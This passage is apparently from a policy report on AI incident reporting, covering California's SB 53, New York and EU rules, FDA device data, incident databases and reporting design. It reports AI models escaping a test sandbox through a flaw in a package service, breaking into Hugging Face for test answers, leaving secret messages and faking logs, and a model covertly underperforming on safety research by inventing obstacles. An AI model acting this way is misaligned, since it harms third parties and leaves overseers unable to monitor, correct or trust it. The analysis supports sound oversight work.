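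According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments in September 2025 limited some of the bill's reporting categories to events that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Deception is the only remaining category that can cover a near miss. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill was weaker after lobbying by the tech industry.

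The act's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition, which also covers a theft of weights that only damages property. That definition helps determine which employees get protection, but not what the company must report.

### What the state receives and what the public sees

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If death or serious injury is imminent, they must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model.

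A complete report could therefore be very short. A developer could write, hypothetically, that on March 3 a model altered its own activity log during an internal coding task, and that this qualifies because the model deceived the company in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. The developer wouldn't have to name the model, grade the severity, explain the cause or say how many similar tasks went normally. The requirement to explain why the event qualifies is still useful, because an official can check the reasoning against the statute.

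A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. The Cruise case is a good argument for requiring amendments, because the company's early crash reports left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

Members of the public can also file reports, through a confidential portal described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

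Large developers must also send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and the office must restrict access to staff who need the information. The summaries matter because companies use their most capable models internally before anyone else can, often with fewer safeguards. But they describe what a company thinks might happen, so they resemble impact assessments more than incident reports.

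California's public-records law doesn't apply to incident reports or internal-use summaries. The state can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Its yearly report to the legislature and governor will contain only anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, and doesn't have to cover the internal-use summaries.

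The yearly figure will cover incidents that the office has reviewed, so a report that arrives in late December may be counted in the next year's total. The figure could also combine developers' reports with reviewed reports from the public. Because few companies train models this large, a detailed description of two or three incidents might identify the developer. That gives the office a reason to publish little more than the number.

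Future totals could also fall for a purely legal reason. Cal OES can designate a federal reporting standard as an adequate substitute, even if that standard doesn't require reports to California. A developer that opted into it would comply with state law, but its incidents would no longer be included in the state's count.

### The state's first test case

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The test environment's only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models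 and data, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He was clearly right about three of the four categories. No injuries were reported, nobody has said that the weights were stolen, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

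The deception category is much harder to dismiss. The law's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to elicit hacking, although KQED reads the law as excluding this kind of evaluation. In late August, after Snow spoke, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident. Mission Local reports that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

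The remaining question is whether this demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. A cyberattack without human oversight is one of the three behaviors in the act's definition, which favors reporting. But stealing test answers is far less serious than causing $1 billion in damage, and the act doesn't explain how to measure the increase. Cal OES may have been right, but it answered before the best public evidence against its conclusion came out.

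The case also exposes a weakness in the 15-day deadline, which starts when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped it days earlier. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report, and one that never notices an incident doesn't have to report it.

### The public record in December 2026

No official count of incidents exists yet. In August 2026 the state's online entry for the yearly report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed a due date of January 1, 2027 and no filing. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page didn't list a filing either. No penalty for failing to report under SB 53 appears to be public. At the August hearing the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

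California's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and later issued a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state sued the company on November 16 (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The caption of the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53, although unfair-competition claims can rest on breaches of other statutes.

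The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give details of every incident it knew about. No court has tested these allegations. There is no total to compare the figure with, and it isn't clear what OpenAI counted as losing control, so some of the incidents may be trivial. Still, the state says it got the number by investigating the company. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report a loss of control that injured nobody, unless deception was involved.

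### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, shares California's definition but gives developers much less time to report. Illinois has also passed a frontier law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the high-risk systems built on them, and its duty to report serious incidents applies to models with "systemic risk".

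| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing threshold** | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ |
| **Trigger** | Four kinds of critical safety incident | California's definition | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and major disruption of critical infrastructure |
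| **Deadline** | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| **Publication** | Anonymized yearly report | Yearly report by a new state office | No general duty to publish incident reports |
| **Start** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duty since August 2, 2025; Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 |

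New York's 72-hour deadline, compared with California's 15 days, will make less difference than it seems to, because it mainly affects developers that have already accepted that they have an incident. If a developer decides that an event doesn't meet the definition, it doesn't have to report the event in either state.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, differs more. It gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including the theft of its weights, and lists these separately from deaths and injuries. The Hugging Face attack looks much closer to reportable under the code than under SB 53, though lawyers could argue about how far the duty extends to models still in testing. The code's initial reports go to regulators, so Europeans wouldn't necessarily learn about an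 incident sooner than Californians.

### Classifying three events from the fall of 2026

Three later events show how the California definition applies to different kinds of problems at a frontier developer. The conclusions below are interpretations of the statute, since no official ruling on any of these events is public.

| Event | Closest category | Elements met | Elements missing | Likely result |
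|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Anthropic's business systems | Weights | Unauthorized access to the company | Access to weights; death or injury | Not reportable |
| Arrest of an OpenAI engineer | Weights | None | Access to weights; death or injury | Not reportable |
| OpenAI model's hidden poor work on safety research | Deception | Probably deception; behavior outside a test designed to elicit it | Clear intent to subvert controls; clear increase in catastrophic risk | Arguable |

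In October, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. The access was unauthorized, but the act covers unauthorized access only when it involves model weights. There is also no sign that Cathedral lost control of its agents. Even if the agents had copied the weights of Anthropic's best model, the act would still not require a report, because nobody was hurt.

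TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that an engineer was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and that OpenAI saw no sign of access to model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. This is an easier case because no AI model did anything wrong, so even a much broader definition of an AI incident could sensibly leave it out. The arrest would be relevant to a regulator assessing how well OpenAI protects its weights from its own staff, but SB 53 addresses that mainly by requiring large developers to publish their security practices.

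OpenAI's report, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), is the closest of the three. Staff had seen the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

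Inventing an obstacle is a deceptive technique, and the model used it against its developer. Staff noticed the behavior in real work, so the exclusion for evaluations shouldn't apply to those cases, though it might apply to the matched tasks. It is less clear that the model was trying to subvert controls or monitoring. Monitors can miss poor work even when a model makes no special effort to hide it. But some of the research was meant to improve the company's safeguards, so sabotaging it could weaken future controls even if the model didn't interfere with the current ones.

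The behavior's connection to catastrophic risk is debatable. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitors, and said an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. That makes the motive look less sinister, but a model that secretly does bad work on tasks it disapproves of is hard to rely on for safety research, whatever its reasons. A cautious developer would report this, though another could defend not reporting it. If OpenAI did file a report, the public-records exemption would keep it secret.

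### How far outsiders can rely on a developer's account

Because the filings are confidential, outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies choose to publish. On October 20, 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend.

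METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, the report's conclusion might not hold for a more capable model, even if the company's procedures stay the same.

METR's review called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

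One review isn't enough to show that withheld material usually makes a company look worse. Companies can also have good reasons to withhold it, since publishing examples of failed monitoring might help someone evade the monitoring. SB 53 lets developers redact material from the documents they must publish if doing so protects trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But readers can't tell from a description of the kind of material removed whether it would change the conclusion.

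Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see the withheld examples and publish an unflattering assessment. OpenAI set narrower terms for the Hugging Face investigation. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards worked or how it investigated and fixed the problem. Their findings about the agents can still be accurate, but readers can't use them to judge how OpenAI handled the incident.

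### Is the definition too narrow?

Cal OES told Mission Local that lawmakers didn't mean SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. There is a sensible case for this limit. If developers had to report every time a model did something unexpected in a test, officials could overlook a dangerous incident among many trivial reports. Developers might also test less aggressively if they had to make a legal filing for each discovery. With a high threshold, any report that arrives deserves immediate attention.

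Defenders can also argue that the confidential summaries on internal use could give the state early warnings that the incident rules miss. Governor Gavin Newsom's office says the law was designed to be updated. In September he ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November his office announced recommendations that include expanded incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

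Critics reply that the law misses the events most useful to learn from. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told KQED that the attack was the first major example of a highly capable model escaping and harming a third party. OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

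The critics have the better argument, mainly because of the law's purpose. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers can write better policy later. According to the act's findings, reporting should inform officials of "ongoing and emerging risks". A rule that usually requires reports only after someone has been injured can't do that well, because by then the risk has already emerged.

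The volume of reports is also less of a concern than it sounds. Even if all of OpenAI's alleged losses of control were reportable, officials would receive a little over 80 short documents, which a few of them could read in a week. The internal-use summaries are a poor substitute for incident reports, because a company can assess a risk as low without listing the times its models escaped.

From January 2027, the act requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident. The legislature would have to take that up separately.

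## Checking reports against outside sources

California's first count of critical safety incidents will include only those that were reported. Outsiders can estimate how many are missing by using evidence that the reporting company doesn't control.

### Re-inspection, comparison and planted cases

The most direct check is to re-examine a random sample of cases that nobody reported. Suppose the agency with the pay-slip tool refuses 10,000 families and reports no mistakes. An inspector recalculates 300 of the refusals, chosen at random, and finds that six were wrong. That is 2%, so the agency probably refused about 200 families wrongly, with a 95% range of roughly 70 to 430. New York's Comptroller did something similar by re-checking employers that the city had already reviewed.

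Re-inspection is better at finding errors than injuries. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which reviewers found actively harmful advice from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. In 67 cases, the advice reached the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no serious adverse events that the researchers attributed to the AI. A rule requiring reports only of serious injuries would have produced no reports from that trial, so a regulator relying on it would not have learned about the harmful advice.

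Comparing filing rates among similar companies takes less work. If four vendors each file about ten reports per million decisions, a fifth vendor with a million decisions and no reports needs a visit. At the others' rate, it would file none by chance only about once in 22,000 times. The vendor's product could be better, or the vendor could be ignoring its failures.

Investigators can also test a search by planting known cases and counting how many it finds. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife--Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) describes a similar test on road records, in which 25%, 50% or 75% of confirmed animal collisions are relabelled as ordinary crashes to see whether the method recovers the known undercount. An AI regulator could hide 20 confirmed software errors among an agency's ordinary complaints. If its auditors find 15 of the 20, they are catching about 75%. If they also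 find 30 real errors that nobody had labelled, the complaints probably contain about 40 such errors in total. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the unlabelled ones.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Matching reports to complaints, lawsuits, news stories or insurance claims shows which known events are missing from the official record. Researchers have done this with police records of robotaxi crashes. They can also use the size of the overlap to estimate how many events nobody has recorded.

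Suppose a regulator holds reports of 40 wrongful refusals, a legal-aid group's independent database holds 30, and 12 appear in both. The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different events. The regulator has 12 of the group's 30 events, or 40%. If it has the same share of all wrongful refusals, then its 40 reports are 40% of the total:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

About 42 events are therefore on neither list. Because only 12 events are on both lists, the estimated total has a wide 95% range of roughly 65 to 130, and that range accounts only for chance.

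The estimate also depends on recognizing the same event in both lists. If a misspelled name hides three of the 12 matches, the estimate rises to 133. In *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000) address this problem with a method from wildlife research, where animals sometimes lose their tags. Matching is especially hard for medical AI. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) reviewed databases from 20 regulatory bodies and found that most don't label devices that use AI. The same product may also have different names in different countries.

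A bigger problem is that both lists may favor famous events. In this invented case, there are really 140 wrongful refusals, and 40 of them attracted publicity:

| | Famous | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| On the regulator's list | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| On the independent list | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| On both | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Two-list estimate | 40 | 100 | 100 |

The lists have the same sizes and overlap as before, so the formula still gives 100, which is 40 too low. The famous cases make the regulator's coverage look better than it is. HRDAG (2015), a group that estimates undocumented killings, explains that two lists that tend to include the same events always lower the estimate. Lists that concentrate on different regions or periods raise it.

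Estimating the famous and obscure cases separately gives the right answer here, but the estimate for obscure cases depends on only two matches. With one more match it would fall from 100 to 67, and with one fewer it would rise to 200. A third list helps analysts estimate how the lists depend on each other. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) combines several reporting systems to estimate the missing incidents and the deaths in them. But a family that believed its refusal letter and told nobody won't appear on any list, however many are added. When famous events are more likely to be listed, as is usually true of AI failures, the two-list estimate is best read as a minimum.

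### AI devices in the FDA's database

The FDA began requiring manufacturers to report device problems long before most medical AI existed, so its rules are a good test of whether a general reporting form works for medical AI.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 through 2023. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, counted 1,247 devices and 1,852 reports up to July 2025. Most devices have no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports for only 36 devices, 5.2% of those studied.

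Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports they found, but their table doesn't support a figure that high. In it, 34% of reports fall under the product code for a system that identifies microbes, and 29% under the code for a blood-glucose monitor. The top four codes together account for 82%. The reports are still very concentrated, but that doesn't show that these products are the most dangerous. Some users of the glucose monitor had made mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

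Many reports also lack basic information, and reports on AI devices are worse than the rest:

| Missing field | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The location matters more for AI than for a hip implant, because software that works well in one hospital may do badly with another hospital's patients.

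The form records each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. About 91% of the reports on AI devices described malfunctions and two described deaths, but the text of both death reports indicates that the device wasn't responsible. Li and colleagues had a language model reclassify the reports without seeing the manufacturers' codes. The model's event type differed from the manufacturer's in 119 of 1,841 reports. Human reviewers then compared a sample of the disputed codes without knowing who had assigned them. When they had a preference, they chose the model's code 88% of the time.

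Manufacturers overstated the harm in some reports and understated it in others. The reviewers agreed that three "deaths" should have been classified as malfunctions. They also agreed that one "injury" should have been classified as a death, because the patient had stopped breathing during an MRI scan and the camera's position had kept staff from noticing her distress. That case and many of the malfunctions had little to do with AI. For example, manufacturers had reported "poor quality image" for an ultrasound system when the report's text described a broken probe.

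The form can miss a serious fault in the AI itself. Suppose software tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, and only 30 have it. The software is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it, because some patients with an 80% chance of a disease will be healthy, so nobody would have a malfunction to report. Babic and colleagues point out that the form has no place for this kind of error, for performance that worsens as the patients change, or for a tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. They propose that manufacturers provide quarterly updates on performance and conditions of use.

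Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, provide a second list to compare with the FDA's. They checked 903 devices against FDA reports and against safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries:

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Later or earlier recalled |
|---|---|---|
| FDA reports only | 36 | 6 |
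| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| Both | 16 | 8 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

The two-list formula gives 52 × 41 / 16, or about 133 devices with problems, compared with 77 known ones. That estimate is unreliable because a device sold only in the United States can't appear in the European notices, and the two lists record different kinds of event. The recalls are more informative. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 were on neither list. This doesn't prove that 22 companies broke the rules, because some manufacturers may have found the fault before it affected anyone. But a regulator who watched only the two lists would have had no warning about those 22 devices.

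### What public incident databases add

Public databases include failures that no one has a duty to report. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database, which had 1,460 incidents, with the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

The difference in size mostly reflects how the two collect cases. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what counts as an incident. The OECD's monitor groups news articles with software and classifies them with language models. It processes news in four-day windows, so it may count an article that appears a week after the first reports as a second incident.

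Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned 77 matches for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. The AI Incident Database returned 12 matches, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of those instances came from two broad entries, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

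Both databases rely mainly on the press, so they overrepresent dramatic events reported in English. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of the incidents in AIAAIC, a similar database, came from the United States. Coverage also depends on who contributes, and 123 named people supplied about 84% of submissions to the AI Incident Database. Companies rarely fill the gaps. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that only 5.8% of new incidents since 2023, when editors began recording responses, had a public response from a developer or user of the system.

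People also disagree about which entries count. In Mengesha and colleagues' study, agreement between human raters was 0.56 for injuries involving self-driving cars and 0.68 for chatbots and self-harm, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Using several language models doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models to sort 6,639 incidents into categories and had to set aside a group on which the models' answers didn't agree.

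Neither database has a denominator, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated one for the chatbot cases. They took OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and applied it to estimated American use of all chatbots. By this estimate, such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those with a harmful or inadequate response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to 33%.

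The decline in OpenAI's failure rate is plausible, but the rates themselves are uncertain. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately challenging conversations, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Other companies' chatbots may also behave differently. Still, a count of news stories would have shown only that cases were rising, not that chatbots might be becoming safer per conversation.

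### Harm that courts and the press exposed first

Much of the public evidence about chatbots and children comes from news stories and lawsuits. Families say that teenagers confided in chatbots, sometimes over thousands of messages, before killing themselves. Their lawsuits allege that the products lacked adequate safeguards. State attorneys general have since taken action as well.

| Case | What was alleged | What was established |
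|---|---|---|
| Families' suits against Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, and Google | Chatbots contributed to teenagers' mental-health problems and suicides | The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle; a settlement isn't a finding of fault |
| 40 attorneys general in Character.AI's bankruptcy, October 2026 | The company's safety and privacy practices raised serious concerns | The attorneys general asked for protections in any sale; the request itself establishes no past harm |
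| Eight states' suits against OpenAI, October 2026 | ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves and others | No ruling on the claims appears to be public |

*Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, describes the bankruptcy filing. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists the states as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan mass shootings. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Florida had sued the company in June, and British Columbia in September.

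A win for the states might not settle whether ChatGPT caused a particular teenager's suicide, because a court could find OpenAI's safety claims misleading without deciding what led to the death. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the eight suits rely on consumer-protection law. In *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, the Arizona Attorney General's Office says its suit accuses OpenAI of deceiving residents about the product's safety.

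These deaths fell outside the main American reporting duties. A single suicide after long conversations with a chatbot doesn't fit any of SB 53's four categories unless something else happened, such as a loss of control over the model. The FDA's rules cover medical devices, but people usually turn to general-purpose chatbots that no company has put through FDA review as a treatment.

Lawsuits make a poor second list for estimating the total, because the press covers them and the databases collect the coverage. That increases the overlap between the lists regardless of how complete either one is. Lawsuits also overrepresent families who found the messages and could get a lawyer. But a lawsuit can produce the full record of what the system told the user, which the FDA's forms and the news databases usually lack. That record can prove that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to die, though it can't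 show what the teenager would have done without the chatbot. A settlement may also keep the record from the public.

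## Designing incident reporting for frontier models

Lawsuits have exposed some of the harm chatbots do, but they begin only after an injury. A reporting duty is supposed to inform officials sooner, whether or not a victim complains. Its success depends on about ten design choices, from what triggers a report to what happens to a company that doesn't file one. State legislatures have made some of these choices badly, and older industries have tried alternatives to most of them.

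### What triggers a report

The trigger for a report can be an outcome, such as a death, or an event, such as a model leaving its test environment. Outcomes are easy to verify and keep the number of filings small, which is the best argument for the injury thresholds in California's SB 53. But those thresholds left out the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company without injuring anyone. By contrast, South Korea's financial-sector guidance requires a report even when there is only a concern that an incident may occur, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). This gives the supervisor the earliest possible warning, but probably also many false alarms.

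For frontier models, a list of named events would work better than either approach. It could include unauthorized access to weights, a model reaching a network that its developer had closed to it, a model falsifying a log, and an agent destroying data without permission. Staff could check the records for each event without first estimating catastrophic risk. New kinds of failure won't be on the list, so it would need a catch-all clause and a yearly review.

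Vague terms can delay a reporting scheme for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks still lacks a settled definition of a reportable incident. Loopholes also weaken reporting schemes. When state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies didn't report thefts in which the hackers also took the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite.

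Most of the events on such a list would be near misses. They are worth including mainly because they happen more often than harm, so they can alert a developer to a fault before it injures anyone. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm. If a fault in an agent injures someone once in 10 million tasks and nearly does so 300 times as often, a developer that runs a million tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing an injury but should expect about 30 near misses. Nobody knows the true ratio for AI, but even at a ratio of 30, the developer should expect about three near misses.

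The main objection is that officials will receive too many trivial reports. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a handbook chapter, accepts the statistical argument but warns that many reports only remind operators of familiar hazards that are hard to avoid, and that the money might be better spent elsewhere. The state could require individual reports of serious precursors, such as tampering with logs, and a monthly count of familiar ones. If a coding agent tried to use a forbidden tool 4,000 times in March, officials would receive that total instead of 4,000 separate reports.

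### Who files, and how fast

The developer is the obvious party to file incident reports because it has the model's logs, but it often won't be the first to know about an incident, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Ordinary customers tend to complain to whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with product problems told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time.

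A business that builds a service on someone else's model should therefore have to pass serious complaints to the developer. Aviation gets good coverage of incidents from overlapping sources. One study estimated that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

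AI developers don't seem ready for incident reporting. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety frameworks of 11 developers. Six clearly described a channel for reporting problems, and only two, Microsoft and NVIDIA, clearly described a way to trace what their models do in other companies' products. The companies may do more than their frameworks describe.

If a developer decides not to report an incident, its employees may be the only other people who know about it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. A reporting system that relies on employees as a check should protect everyone who works on the model, including contractors.

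A short deadline lets officials respond while they can still limit the damage, but it gives the developer less time to get the facts right. The usual solution is to require a quick notice and a fuller report later. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes that the deadline also vary by severity, from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest.

When the reporting period starts matters more than how many days it lasts, because under both California's and New York's laws a developer that is slow to look for incidents, or slow to decide that one has occurred, gets more time to report. The period should start when anyone at the company has reasonable grounds to suspect a listed event, including grounds that come from an outsider's complaint. The report should also state how long the event went undetected. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to set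 targets for this delay, and reporting it would let a regulator see whether it was growing even if every report arrived on time.

### The form and the denominator

Longer incident forms are more useful to investigators but take companies more time to complete. SB 53 requires so little information that a developer doesn't have to name the model. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 by Singer and colleagues, lists getting enough information on serious incidents among California's remaining tasks. Most details can wait, but the first notice should at least include the model version, what the model did, what permissions it had, what it told people it had done, and who noticed.

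SB 53 also doesn't require developers to report a denominator, which is needed to turn incident counts into rates. Neither the number of users nor the number of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, measures how often a model had the chance to cause harm. For example, a model can process a billion tokens of poetry without ever being able to delete a database. Token counts would still be easy to collect and fairly easy to audit, because developers already use them to bill customers.

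A better denominator is the number of tasks in which the failure could have happened. Suppose a developer finds nine wrongful deletions in two billion chats, a rate of one in 222 million. If the agent had permission to delete records in only 212,000 tasks, the rate for those tasks is about one in 23,600. Developers can reasonably object that usage figures are commercially sensitive, so the state could collect exact numbers and publish only the rates. Developers also shouldn't be free to change what they count. When Apple narrowed its definition of a disengagement, its test cars seemed to improve about 6,000-fold.

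### Recipients, auditors and penalties

Companies may tell a regulator less than they would tell an agency that can't punish them, but that agency may be able to do less with what it learns. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make the regulators themselves look bad. California partly separates receiving reports from enforcing the law, since its emergency-services office receives the reports and only the attorney general can sue under SB 53. But the office may share reports with other state agencies, so a developer can't count on the separation.

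Developers may also have to report the same event to several governments. California, New York and Illinois all have frontier laws with incident reporting, and Duball writes that companies have begun adopting a self-regulatory framework from President Trump. Cybersecurity is an example to avoid, with at least 45 reporting requirements at 22 federal agencies. The Coast Guard's National Response Center has a simpler system, which takes reports of pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea through one contact point and sends each to the right agency.

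Someone then has to check the reports. A company can hire an auditor quickly, and that auditor may know the technology well, but New York City's audits of hiring tools show how much such auditors can miss. Outside researchers are more independent, though OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood Research could examine after the Hugging Face attack. Harvard's Belfer Center concluded from cyberattacks that neither in-house nor third-party investigations can replace an independent board, which would probably need subpoena power.

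Auditors should spend much of their time on events that developers decided not to report. The law could require developers to log each of these events and the reason for not reporting it. If a developer logged 400 such events, and an auditor reviewed 60 at random and disagreed with three of the decisions, the developer probably should have reported about 20 of the 400. The sample is small, so the true number could be from about four to 56.

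A fine for an incident discourages both carelessness and reporting. A fine for failing to report is safer, if it is large enough. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could face it. Mandatory reporting can still change behavior. Wei and Heim cite a study that found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%.

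India's guidelines instead propose a national AI incident database in which reporting carries no threat of a penalty. Of the 20 jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance*, only India had deliberately left out penalties. Leaving them out makes sense for voluntary reports of near misses but is harder to defend when a company hides an injury.

### Aviation's protected reports

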